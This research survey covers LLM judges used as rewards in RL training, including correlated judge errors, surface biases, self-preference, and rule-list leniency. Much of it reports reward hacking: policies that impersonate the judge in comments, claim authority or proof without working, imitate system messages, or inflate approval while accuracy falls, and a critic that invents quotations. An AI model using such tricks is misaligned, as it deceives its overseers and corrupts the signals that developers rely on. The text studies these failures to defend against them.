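Stronger models' mistakes do not seem to be more independent of each other. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the language-inference tests with 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent judges. A different panel of 32, which judged whether online comments were toxic, was worth 1.68. The formula for the effective number gives average correlations of 0.43 to 0.49 for the language-inference results, compared with 0.33 to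 0.39 for Kohli's nine judges on the same three tasks. Part of the increase may come from the choice of models, as the larger panel has up to five from one company.

Li and colleagues also avoided the problem of disputed labels by comparing how the panel's votes split with how the human labellers split. If 60% of people choose one label and 40% another, a perfect panel would split the same way. On this measure, the 32 judges did about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly have helped. But replacing at most two members of a panel made up of the five or seven most accurate models made its errors more diverse and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models removed ranked among the top six in accuracy, while their replacements ranked 15th or lower. Li and colleagues chose and tested these panels on the same items, so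 the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

Earlier research also found that models share mistakes. Kohli cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that on some benchmarks models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that the same study found highly correlated errors among the larger and more accurate models, even across companies. It also cites Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. These findings suggest that the judges on a panel made up only of frontier models will tend to make the same mistakes.

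Rao and Callison-Burch tested judges on material closer to what a policy would write, such as essays, dialogue, chatbot replies and medical advice. Each judge gave 5,003 verdicts, each on one answer and one criterion. On all seven datasets with graded criteria, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. For essays by language learners, agreement (a weighted form of kappa) was 0.38 between judges, 0.18 between judges and people, and 0.50 between human raters. On the dialogue datasets, judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, so noisy human labels may explain much of the gap between judge-judge and judge-human agreement there. Most judges also gave lower grades than people did, though GRPO cancels a shift that is the same for every answer to a prompt.

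They found that Jev shares its most confident errors with language models that reason before answering, even though Jev writes no text and only returns a probability for each permitted verdict. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96% of the verdicts from GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated its error, compared with about half if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated these errors too.

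Judges tend to find the same kinds of mistake hard to detect. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 graded medical answers and copies of them with an inserted error. All three were best at detecting the error when it was a missed contraindication, a wrong treatment, or a misjudgement of urgency in either direction. Wrong dosages, wrong thresholds, overconfidence, overgeneralisation and failure to ask for needed information were each among the five hardest error types for at least two of the three, so a panel of these graders would be a poor safeguard against wrong dosages, for example.

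*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested five judges and found that clarifying the rubrics without human labels made the judges agree more with one another, but no more with people than before. A developer who sees only the panel's scores could easily mistake the added agreement for an improvement.

### Length, formatting and other surface features

Shared errors matter most when they favour something a policy can easily produce. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured twelve such biases using pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. For length, formatting and citations, a language model rewrote the pair so that only the worse answer had the feature. For the other two biases in the table, only the order of the answers or the accompanying text changed. The table gives the share of initially correct preferences that became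 wrong.

| Advantage given to the worse answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 66.0% | 11.2% | 22.5% | 30.5% | 13.0% |
| Attractive formatting | 41.1% | 22.1% | 17.6% | 13.7% | 12.2% |
| Citations or appeals to authority | 28.2% | 3.1% | 10.6% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| A note that most people prefer it | 43.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 8.8% | 22.6% |
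| First position | 52.8% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 25.4% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the oldest of these judges and by far the worst. For the others, the percentages probably overstate the bias because some verdicts change by chance. Across all twelve tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to right on 291, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

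However, the test may miss the biases that matter most for a panel. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the rewritten pairs and discarded those on which it no longer preferred the better answer. This removes pairs where the rewriting changed the quality of the answers, but also pairs where the added feature caused Gemini to misjudge them. If other judges share Gemini's weaknesses, the test is missing the most misleading examples.

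Position bias is common but easy to reduce. All nine of Kohli's judges favored the answer labelled A on RewardBench, although the prompt warned them against it. A developer can remove much of this bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. The bias doesn't arise if the judge scores one answer at a time. Reordering doesn't help with biases related to length and formatting, because those are features of the answer itself.

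In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven judges, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, score single answers from 1 to 10 with and without irrelevant cues, such as academic-style citations or a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful. Negative cues, such as a label attributing the answer to GPT-2, lowered scores more than positive ones raised them. The positive cues are the relevant ones for training, because a policy gains nothing by adding cues that lower its score. Their smaller effect could still matter, since GRPO magnifies small score differences when the answers in a group otherwise receive similar scores.

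### Judges and their own families

Many judges are also too generous to their own answers and to those of related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains a comma or whether code passes a test. They looked only at criteria that answers had failed, and compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers and those of unrelated models. For instructions about form, eleven of twelve judges wrongly passed their own answers more often, but the evidence was statistically clear for only two. For code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, and GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely, even though 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on code were correct. This may not be favouritism, because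 a model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code may misunderstand it again when it judges the code.

Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Llama 4 Maverick, however, was harder on its own answers than on other models'.

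A judge's preference for its own answers can extend to its whole model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families ranked the same answers. The preference for a judge's own answers was almost the same with a rubric (1.22 places) as without one (1.26 places). *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work showing that judges also favour models that behave like them, regardless of family.

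GRPO would cancel a bonus that a judge gave to every answer from a related policy, but it would not cancel the false accepts that Pombal and colleagues measured, because those benefit only failed answers.

### Leniency in long lists of rules

A judge's verdict on a criterion can also depend on what else is in the prompt. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 500 conversations and 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's published rules for its models. The judges checked each rule separately and then all 57 at once. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old and was told that it generally was and that they could try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this answer broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but it found no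 violations when it checked all 57 rules together.

Depending on the judge, verdicts on 65% to 79% of the rules changed by a statistically significant amount when other rules were present, nearly always toward leniency. The judges' overall judgments almost always matched the rule-by-rule lists they wrote in the same response, so the change came from how they read individual rules and not from mistakes in combining their verdicts. All six judges shifted in the same direction, so averaging their verdicts would not restore the stricter reading.

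Liao and colleagues also report that contradictions between the overall verdict and the separate checks became more common as the list of rules grew, from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. This increase is less informative than it looks, because a judge with a false alarm rate of just 1% on each check would still flag 44% of good replies at least once across 57 independent checks. It is also unclear whether the stricter reading is always correct, since nobody established the right verdicts. In another of their examples, the reply urged someone who was slightly drunk to take the wheel from a much drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B counted this as encouraging illegal behaviour when given only that rule and as encouraging safety when given all 57, and both readings are defensible.

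Requiring a written verdict on every rule reduced the contradictions for three judges and increased them for two. Training one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to match its own separate verdicts cut the share of conversations with contradictions from 71% to 38%. Rubrics for training usually have far fewer than 57 criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch, who used shorter rubrics, reached the same main conclusions whether judges saw one criterion at a time or the whole list. The problem is probably most serious for developers who put an entire code of conduct into a judge's prompt.

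### Similar scores with different errors

Accuracy figures usually combine false accepts and false rejects, although the two affect a policy differently. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on a long report with 624 pairs of claims and cited sources. They had deliberately falsified many of the claims or given them unsuitable sources. Each judge made 1,248 decisions, two for each pair: whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

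Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of accepted citations that are good with the share of good citations that the judge accepts. On factual support, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini had nearly the same F1. The published rates make it possible to reconstruct their errors approximately:

| Judge | F1 | Bad citations accepted (of 509) | Good citations rejected (of 115) |
|---|---|---|---|
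| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 12 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 71 | 21 |

A policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as its judge would often lose reward for sound citations and might learn to cite less. GPT-5.4-mini would reward about one bad citation in seven, so a policy trained with it might learn to produce more bad citations.

All eight judges accepted too few sources as relevant, between 43% and 72% when 79% were relevant. The wording of the prompt may partly explain this. The judges were asked whether the source provided supporting information, so they could reasonably reject a source that was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. Judges on a panel usually get the same instructions, so ambiguous wording can cause shared errors that have little to do with similarities between the models. Such errors are much easier to fix by rewriting the prompt than by finding a more independent judge.

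The study covers a single document. Six language models produced the initial labels, and a human reviewer then checked and corrected them. Any mistake that all six models made would remain in the labels if the reviewer also missed it.

In *NPCBench* (2026), a test on the treatment of a throat cancer, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with physicians on only 52% of the criteria they considered met, and on 86% of those they considered unmet. A judge that overlooks what an answer contains withholds deserved credit if the criterion describes something the answer should include, but fails to deduct points if the criterion describes an error. It can therefore be too harsh on good content and too lenient on dangerous advice in the same answer.

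### Fixed answers and trained policies

None of the answers in these tests came from a policy trained against the judges that graded them, so the error rates do not reflect how training would change the answers. If a panel overlooks wrong dosages but only one answer in a thousand contains one, the panel's measured accuracy would barely fall. Training could still make such answers common if they earned more reward than correct ones.

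Kohli and Li et al. also computed these correlations across different items. The correlations therefore include errors that would cancel under GRPO, such as when nine judges all misunderstand a question and misjudge every answer to it in the same way. Liao et al. and Leung et al. warn of consequences for training, but neither group trained a policy to test whether these occur.

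## Training against a judge when the right answers are known

To see what a policy learns from a judge's mistakes, researchers can train it on problems with known answers without using those answers in training. The policy writes a solution, the judge decides without an answer key whether it is right, and the verdict is the reward. A program also checks the final answers against the key, but only for the researchers' records. If the judge's approval and the policy's accuracy rise together, the policy is learning to solve the problems, but if only approval rises, it is learning to convince the judge. A control run that uses the answer key for the reward, with the rest of the training unchanged, shows what the policy could have learned from a reward without errors.

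*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) made a similar comparison with human evaluators. Policies trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade people of wrong answers. When a policy was trained on the true reward instead, people judged its programs with more confidence and better calibration. They were more often unsure about its answers to reading questions, because its training did not reward good explanations.

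### A judge alone and a judge with a critic

Among the studies with language model judges, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, has the most capable policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The researchers trained it on half of a private set of competition problems, similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and used the other half for validation. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers intended the policy to overtake the judge, because they expect developers to use current models to judge the next generation.

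The judge assessed each solution eight times to reduce noise, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. When this was the only reward, that share kept rising, while accuracy on the validation problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the solutions' actual correctness also declined steadily.

The policy had learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The policy also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although nobody had changed the judge. The policy's habits also worked on unfamiliar problems. The gap between training and validation reward was much smaller with the judge than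 with the answer key, perhaps because a judge's errors vary less from problem to problem than the mathematics does.

Debate adds a critic, and one round works like this:

1. The policy reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as the critic. It reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides eight times whether the final answer is right.
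4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. Both roles update the same weights, with about half of each batch training the solver and half the critic.

After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post about the study, explains that the critic may therefore argue unfairly or even lie, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers.

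| Reward in training | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 2.1 points, or about 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. This percentage is rough because it depends on a single run with the answer key. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and wouldn't know to stop the judge-only run at 72.6%.

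Some of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training probably doesn't explain all of it, since their accuracy rose above the baseline's peak before levelling off. In preliminary runs, a critic that was not trained alongside the solver did no better than the judge alone.

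Two simpler ideas did worse than the baseline. The policy hacked the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions, and accuracy peaked lower and fell sooner when the policy had to write short numbered steps.

### The critic also learned to sway the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. A solver that loses whether or not it is right gets little useful information from its reward. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with the word limit, which they enforced through the prompt and a penalty. The critic could still reason privately at any length.

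Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capitals, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe it demanding that the judge reject solutions for supposedly catastrophic flaws. Its standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher when the judge rejected them. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. The reward could also override a prompt that told the solver to give wrong answers, and training still brought the solver's accuracy to about the usual peak.

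Explaining a subtle error may take more words than the 150-word limit allows. The critic may also have been able to recognise more errors than it could persuade the judge to accept. In a separate test, the researchers froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for classifying them correctly, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict.

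The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The judge-only policy hacked this judge faster, and in debates the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critique raised accuracy close to what the standard judge achieved with a critique alone. The solver's reply brought no advantage with the standard judge.

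Unlike an extra panel member, a critic gives the judge new information and is trained against the current policy. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a policy trained strongly against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws in it unless something counteracts this. If they are right, a fixed panel of frontier models would also be vulnerable, but their experiments used only one fairly weak judge.

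### Wrong answers that convince other judges

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether errors learned from one judge also fool others. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, was both the policy and the judge. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, then accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the key. Training then used pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer to make the accepted kind more likely. This method, direct preference optimization, differs from GRPO but also rewards whatever the judge approves.

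Zhou turned off the model's reasoning and allowed only a final answer and a short trace, which kept its accuracy at about 21%. Training raised the judge's approval from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control run that used the answer key to choose the pairs, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the judge's approval was not inflated.

The low starting accuracy partly explains why the gap became so large. It follows from the definitions that

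approval − accuracy = (share of wrong answers × false accept rate) − (share of right answers × false reject rate)

The gap therefore cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. In the main experiment, the limit was 79 points and the gap was 74. In a related test where the model could reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy, which left few wrong answers for the judge to accept, and the gap was only 9 points.

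Zhou then gave the answers to other judges, which had taken no part in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers they accepted in one of the runs:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

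Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although the policy had learned only from Qwen3-4B. However, the unanimous panel's 55% comes mostly from how often each member accepts wrong answers on its own. If the three judges had erred independently at the rates in the table, the panel would have accepted 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% after. Shared errors added about 20 points before training and only 8 after, because by then each judge already accepted most wrong answers.

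Training against the panel itself, with approval by all three judges as the reward, did not change accuracy but raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. This is direct evidence against relying on unanimity, but only for small judges that accepted many wrong answers from the start. Current frontier models can easily solve grade-school problems, so a panel of them should make far fewer errors on these problems.

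The training judge could solve 93% of the problems itself. When told to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. This fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Zhou also had the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and rewarded the policy when the two answers matched. In those runs the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

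The judge's own solution then serves as an imperfect answer key, so the method needs a judge that can solve the task and an answer that can be compared with the reply's. On programming problems, committing to a solution first helped the larger judges but made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. A judge of medical replies might be able to work out the right dose before reading a reply, but this wouldn't help it assess the reply's tone.

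Hacking also doesn't occur in every run. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, and approval became inflated in three of five runs. One clean run is therefore not enough to conclude that a judge is safe.

### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

A judge might resist hacking because it is good at judging, or because it is much more capable than the policy. In the second case, a developer would have to replace the judge as the policy improves. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations with twelve pairings of policy and judge. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion. All training used GRPO on GSM8K problems, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The judge was asked whether a solution was correct and answered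 "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first. The reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes".

Results for some of the pairings and for the control runs, averaged over repeated runs:

| Judge | Policy | Accuracy at start | Accuracy after 150 steps | Answers accepted, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% | 2% | 62% to 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% | 9% | 68% to 100% |
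| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% | 25% | 57% to 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% | 33% | 47% to 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% | 61% | 66% to 78% |
| Answer key | 0.5B | 33% | 32% | – |
| Answer key | 1.5B | 61% | 65% | – |

Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points at any check in any of the twelve pairings. On a larger test, training against the answer key improved the 1.5B policy by 5.4 points but did not clearly improve the 0.5B policy. The judges could therefore be the reason the 0.5B policy got worse in some runs, but not the reason it failed to improve in the others.

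Accuracy on the training samples was a misleading measure of learning. It rose in eleven of the twelve pairings, for instance from 23% to 47% for the 0.5B policy with the 7B judge. But in the four cases Wang checked, the policy's random samples had mostly become more like its most likely answer, which was right about as often as before.

The accepted errors were ordinary, fluent solutions with a mistake in them. In one solution that the 7B judge accepted, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the total is given as 31 instead of 41. These errors are very different from the impersonation in the DeepMind runs. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies whether such exploits can be predicted before training.

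To compare the two explanations, Wang measured how reliably each judge scored a right answer above a wrong one before training. Judges that did this better were fooled less by the end of training, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). For the judge's lead over the policy, the correlation was −0.30 and compatible with zero. The timing is also evidence against the lead as the main factor, because the 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, but was fooled about 3.5 times sooner.

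Twelve pairings are too few to settle the question, as Wang acknowledges, and the two measures overlap because the lead is calculated partly from the judge's ability. The DeepMind runs with the weakened judge can't settle it either, because weakening a judge also reduces its lead over the policy. Wang hardly tested the case that matters most to frontier developers, in which the policy becomes much more capable than its judge. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it could solve about as many problems as the policy.

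A judge's size was a useful guide to its reliability within a model family but a poor one between families. With the 0.5B policy, the share of wrong answers that the Qwen 7B judge accepted rose from 16% to 47%, which is 37% of the possible increase. The rise was 67% of the possible increase for a Llama 8B judge and 85% for an OLMo 7B judge. A developer would do better to test candidate judges on the policy's own answers than to choose by size.

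Such a test is still no guarantee. Wang cites work by Huang and colleagues in which policies hacked even the more accurate judges of mathematics, especially those that had been fine-tuned. Imitation judges are also fine-tuned, so they may have the same weakness.

A judge from another family may catch some errors that a policy learns from a weak judge. Wang gave a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen 1.5B judge, and Llama accepted them little or no more often than expected without hacking. Answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges also fooled Llama to some extent. This and Zhou's results suggest that adding a different judge helps most against mistakes peculiar to a weak judge, and less against plausible solutions that also convince better judges.

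### Showing the judge the answer and limiting the policy's changes

A judge that is given the correct answer only has to compare the policy's answer with it, but policies can still exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on GSM8K, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge. The judge had the true answers, but the policy still learned to hack it, and the true reward collapsed. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes an accidental case with a stronger judge, GPT-4o, which a policy apparently gamed even though the judge was comparing answers to factual questions with the correct ones. The behaviour never returned after the researchers switched to a simpler judge, so this case is only an anecdote.

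The usual protection, a KL penalty on moving away from the starting policy, discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones. Ackermann and colleagues instead penalise the gradient, which describes how steeply the reward changes as the policy's weights change. They argue that hacks often depend on narrow details, such as specific formatting that confuses the judge, so that a small change to the policy loses much of the reward. The penalty steers training toward policies whose reward is less sensitive to small changes. Training then maximises

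average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Calculating its effect exactly would be expensive, so the researchers compute the gradient a second time at slightly shifted weights and use the difference.

In their GSM8K run without the penalty, the gradient grew as the policy began to hack the judge. With the penalty, the policy did not hack the judge and its true reward improved. They report that this penalty also worked better than the KL penalty across their experiments, which included learned reward models and rule-based rewards. Using a KL penalty and resetting its reference model during training had a similar but weaker effect.

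The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete. It also doesn't show that the penalty keeps a policy away from broad regions where the judge is consistently wrong. A panel's shared preference for long or confident answers might well create such a region, since many small variations of a long answer would earn the same undeserved bonus. The penalty may therefore help less against shared biases than against a formatting trick that works on one small judge.

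### From mathematics to tasks without an answer key

The basic problem also occurs outside arithmetic, although the other tasks tested also have known answers. Zhou generated 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and, without any training, selected the one the judge rated highest. The gap between the judge's approval and success on hidden tests was 59 points for the selected programs, compared with 20 for a single program, while the success rate hardly changed (29% against 27%). On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where the model was already right 89% of the time, training did not inflate the judge's approval.

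Hacking could be milder in open-ended tasks. Polish can't correct a wrong sum, but it can make a medical explanation clearer and therefore better, so a policy that learns to get higher scores from its judge may also improve in some ways. Rubrics can also contain narrower questions, whereas the judge in the DeepMind experiment had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Kenton and colleagues point out that finding a flaw in the reasoning was not enough to decide this, and that the judge might still have to solve the problem itself.

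They also give a reason to expect worse results. Without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. Even a very capable policy's long replies to open-ended prompts will usually miss some criteria, which leaves room for false accepts. And having the judge write its own answer first is no protection if many different answers would be equally good.

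We can infer little from the exact error rates about a panel of current frontier models. Apart from the GPT-4o anecdote, the judges in these experiments were small open-weight models and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and many of the problems would be easy for a frontier model. The results are more relevant to tasks that are difficult for the panel, because its members could also accept plausible mistakes.

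Without an answer key, the DeepMind run with the judge alone would have looked successful throughout, because its reward kept rising. For tasks that have no answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training smaller policies with smaller judges and checking the results with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training. This would still miss errors that both judges share.

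## Predicting which flaw in a judge a policy will exploit

Judges wrongly accept many kinds of answer, but a policy usually learns to exploit only one or two of them. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test does little to predict which ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on mathematics problems with GRPO. A program compared each final answer with the key, and a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, rechecked the answers the program rejected. With this recheck, the policy's average score on mathematics tests reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 for the program alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the small model on labelled verdicts. It recognised 62% of the correct answers the program had rejected, up from 49%, and its approvals were more often correct. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned model learned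 to exploit it, and the policy's average score peaked at 55.6.

The original judge was not free of flaws. It also accepted many meaningless answers in tests, but the policy did not exploit them.

### Exposure

*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, by Lyu, Zhao and Qin of Columbia University, offers an explanation. A policy can learn a trick only if it already produces the trick now and then and the judge rewards it. The researchers multiply the two rates and call the result exposure:

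exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge wrongly accepts

Suppose a training step has 256 answers, 1.2% of them show some pattern, and the judge accepts that pattern 63% of the time. Answers with the pattern then earn an average of 256 × 0.012 × 0.63 = 1.9 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that the judge always accepts but the policy writes only once in 10,000 answers earns about 0.03 per step. *Checking the Checkers* similarly defines exploitable errors as consistent false accepts whose trigger the policy produces often enough for training to reinforce it.

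To test the idea, Lyu, Zhao and Qin used 14 types of pattern, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues. All are crude substitutes for an answer, such as stray symbols, gibberish, the start of a line of reasoning with nothing after it, a bare claim that the answer is correct, or text presented as a message to the grader. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all.

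The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They built three starting policies this way and rotated the percentages so that every pattern had each percentage once. Without the rotation, the patterns the policy already wrote most often might also have been the ones the judge accepted most readily, which would have made it hard to separate the policy's habits from the judge's weaknesses.

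Before training, the researchers measured how often each starting policy produced each pattern in 4,000 sampled answers, and how often each judge accepted it on 471 problems. The judges were given the correct answer and only had to compare each response with it. Their verdicts were the only reward during 300 steps of GRPO. The 36 main runs consisted of 24 with four judges on hard and easy problems, nine with three further judges on hard problems, and three control runs without planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted test answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row.

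The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 33 seeded runs and in none of the controls. The table shows how well each measure would have predicted this.

| Measure taken before training | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern highest (of 12) | AUROC (24 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false accept rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate of producing the pattern alone | 2 | 0.847 |
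| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

AUROC is the probability that a measure gives a randomly chosen exploited pattern a higher risk score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Many of the patterns are easy to rule out because the judges almost never accepted them, so the false accept rate alone does nearly as well as exposure here. It is much less useful for predicting which of the accepted patterns the policy will exploit first. The AUROC of 0.379 for accuracy means the policies hacked the more accurate judges somewhat more often, but this result depends on only four judges, all between 93% and 99% accurate, so it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful.

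Exposure also explains the puzzle in Huang and colleagues' work. Their fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original judge accepted them on 13% and 37%. When the same three starting policies were trained on hard problems with each judge, all three exploited the fine-tuned judge, but only one exploited the original.

The time until exploitation was roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure. The lowest exposure at which exploitation occurred in the main runs was 1.92, which corresponds to about 145 steps. Lower exposures are not necessarily safe, because a run of several thousand steps might give those patterns time to spread, unless the policy stopped producing them first. At the other extreme, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes policies that already hacked in 56% of their answers after fine-tuning. Training on just 320 sampled answers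 raised this share to 98%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

### Ten predictions made in advance

A rule fitted to finished runs can look better than it is, so Lyu, Zhao and Qin also recorded predictions for ten new runs before training. In six of these they planted only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total, and chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one pattern and a single factor to the other. Two of the runs used the same judge:

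| Run | Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Accepted by the judge | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 |
| 1 | Claim of proof without any working | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 |
| 2 | Claim of proof without any working | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 |
| 2 | Imitation of a system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 |

In the first run, the policy exploited the claim of authority, although the judge accepted the other pattern more often. In the second run, the policy exploited the claim of proof, although it produced the other pattern more often. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in all six runs. Each exploit began within the predicted range of steps, but always earlier than the central estimate.

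In the other four runs, a program rejected one pattern to simulate a developer patching that flaw. Exposure predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in three of the four runs, while the false accept rate predicted it in none. In the two runs where the researchers blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited before, the policy exploited another one instead, only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. Fixing the flaw that a policy has found may therefore delay exploitation only briefly.

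Exposure predicts the first exploit, but not later ones. In six runs, a second pattern became common, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most answers in a group show the first pattern, they no longer score much above the group average, and only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can gain an advantage. The policy must still produce that pattern for this to happen. In one run, the better-accepted pattern had already disappeared from the policy's answers, and the first exploit remained.

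### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The original policy had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on the hard problems.

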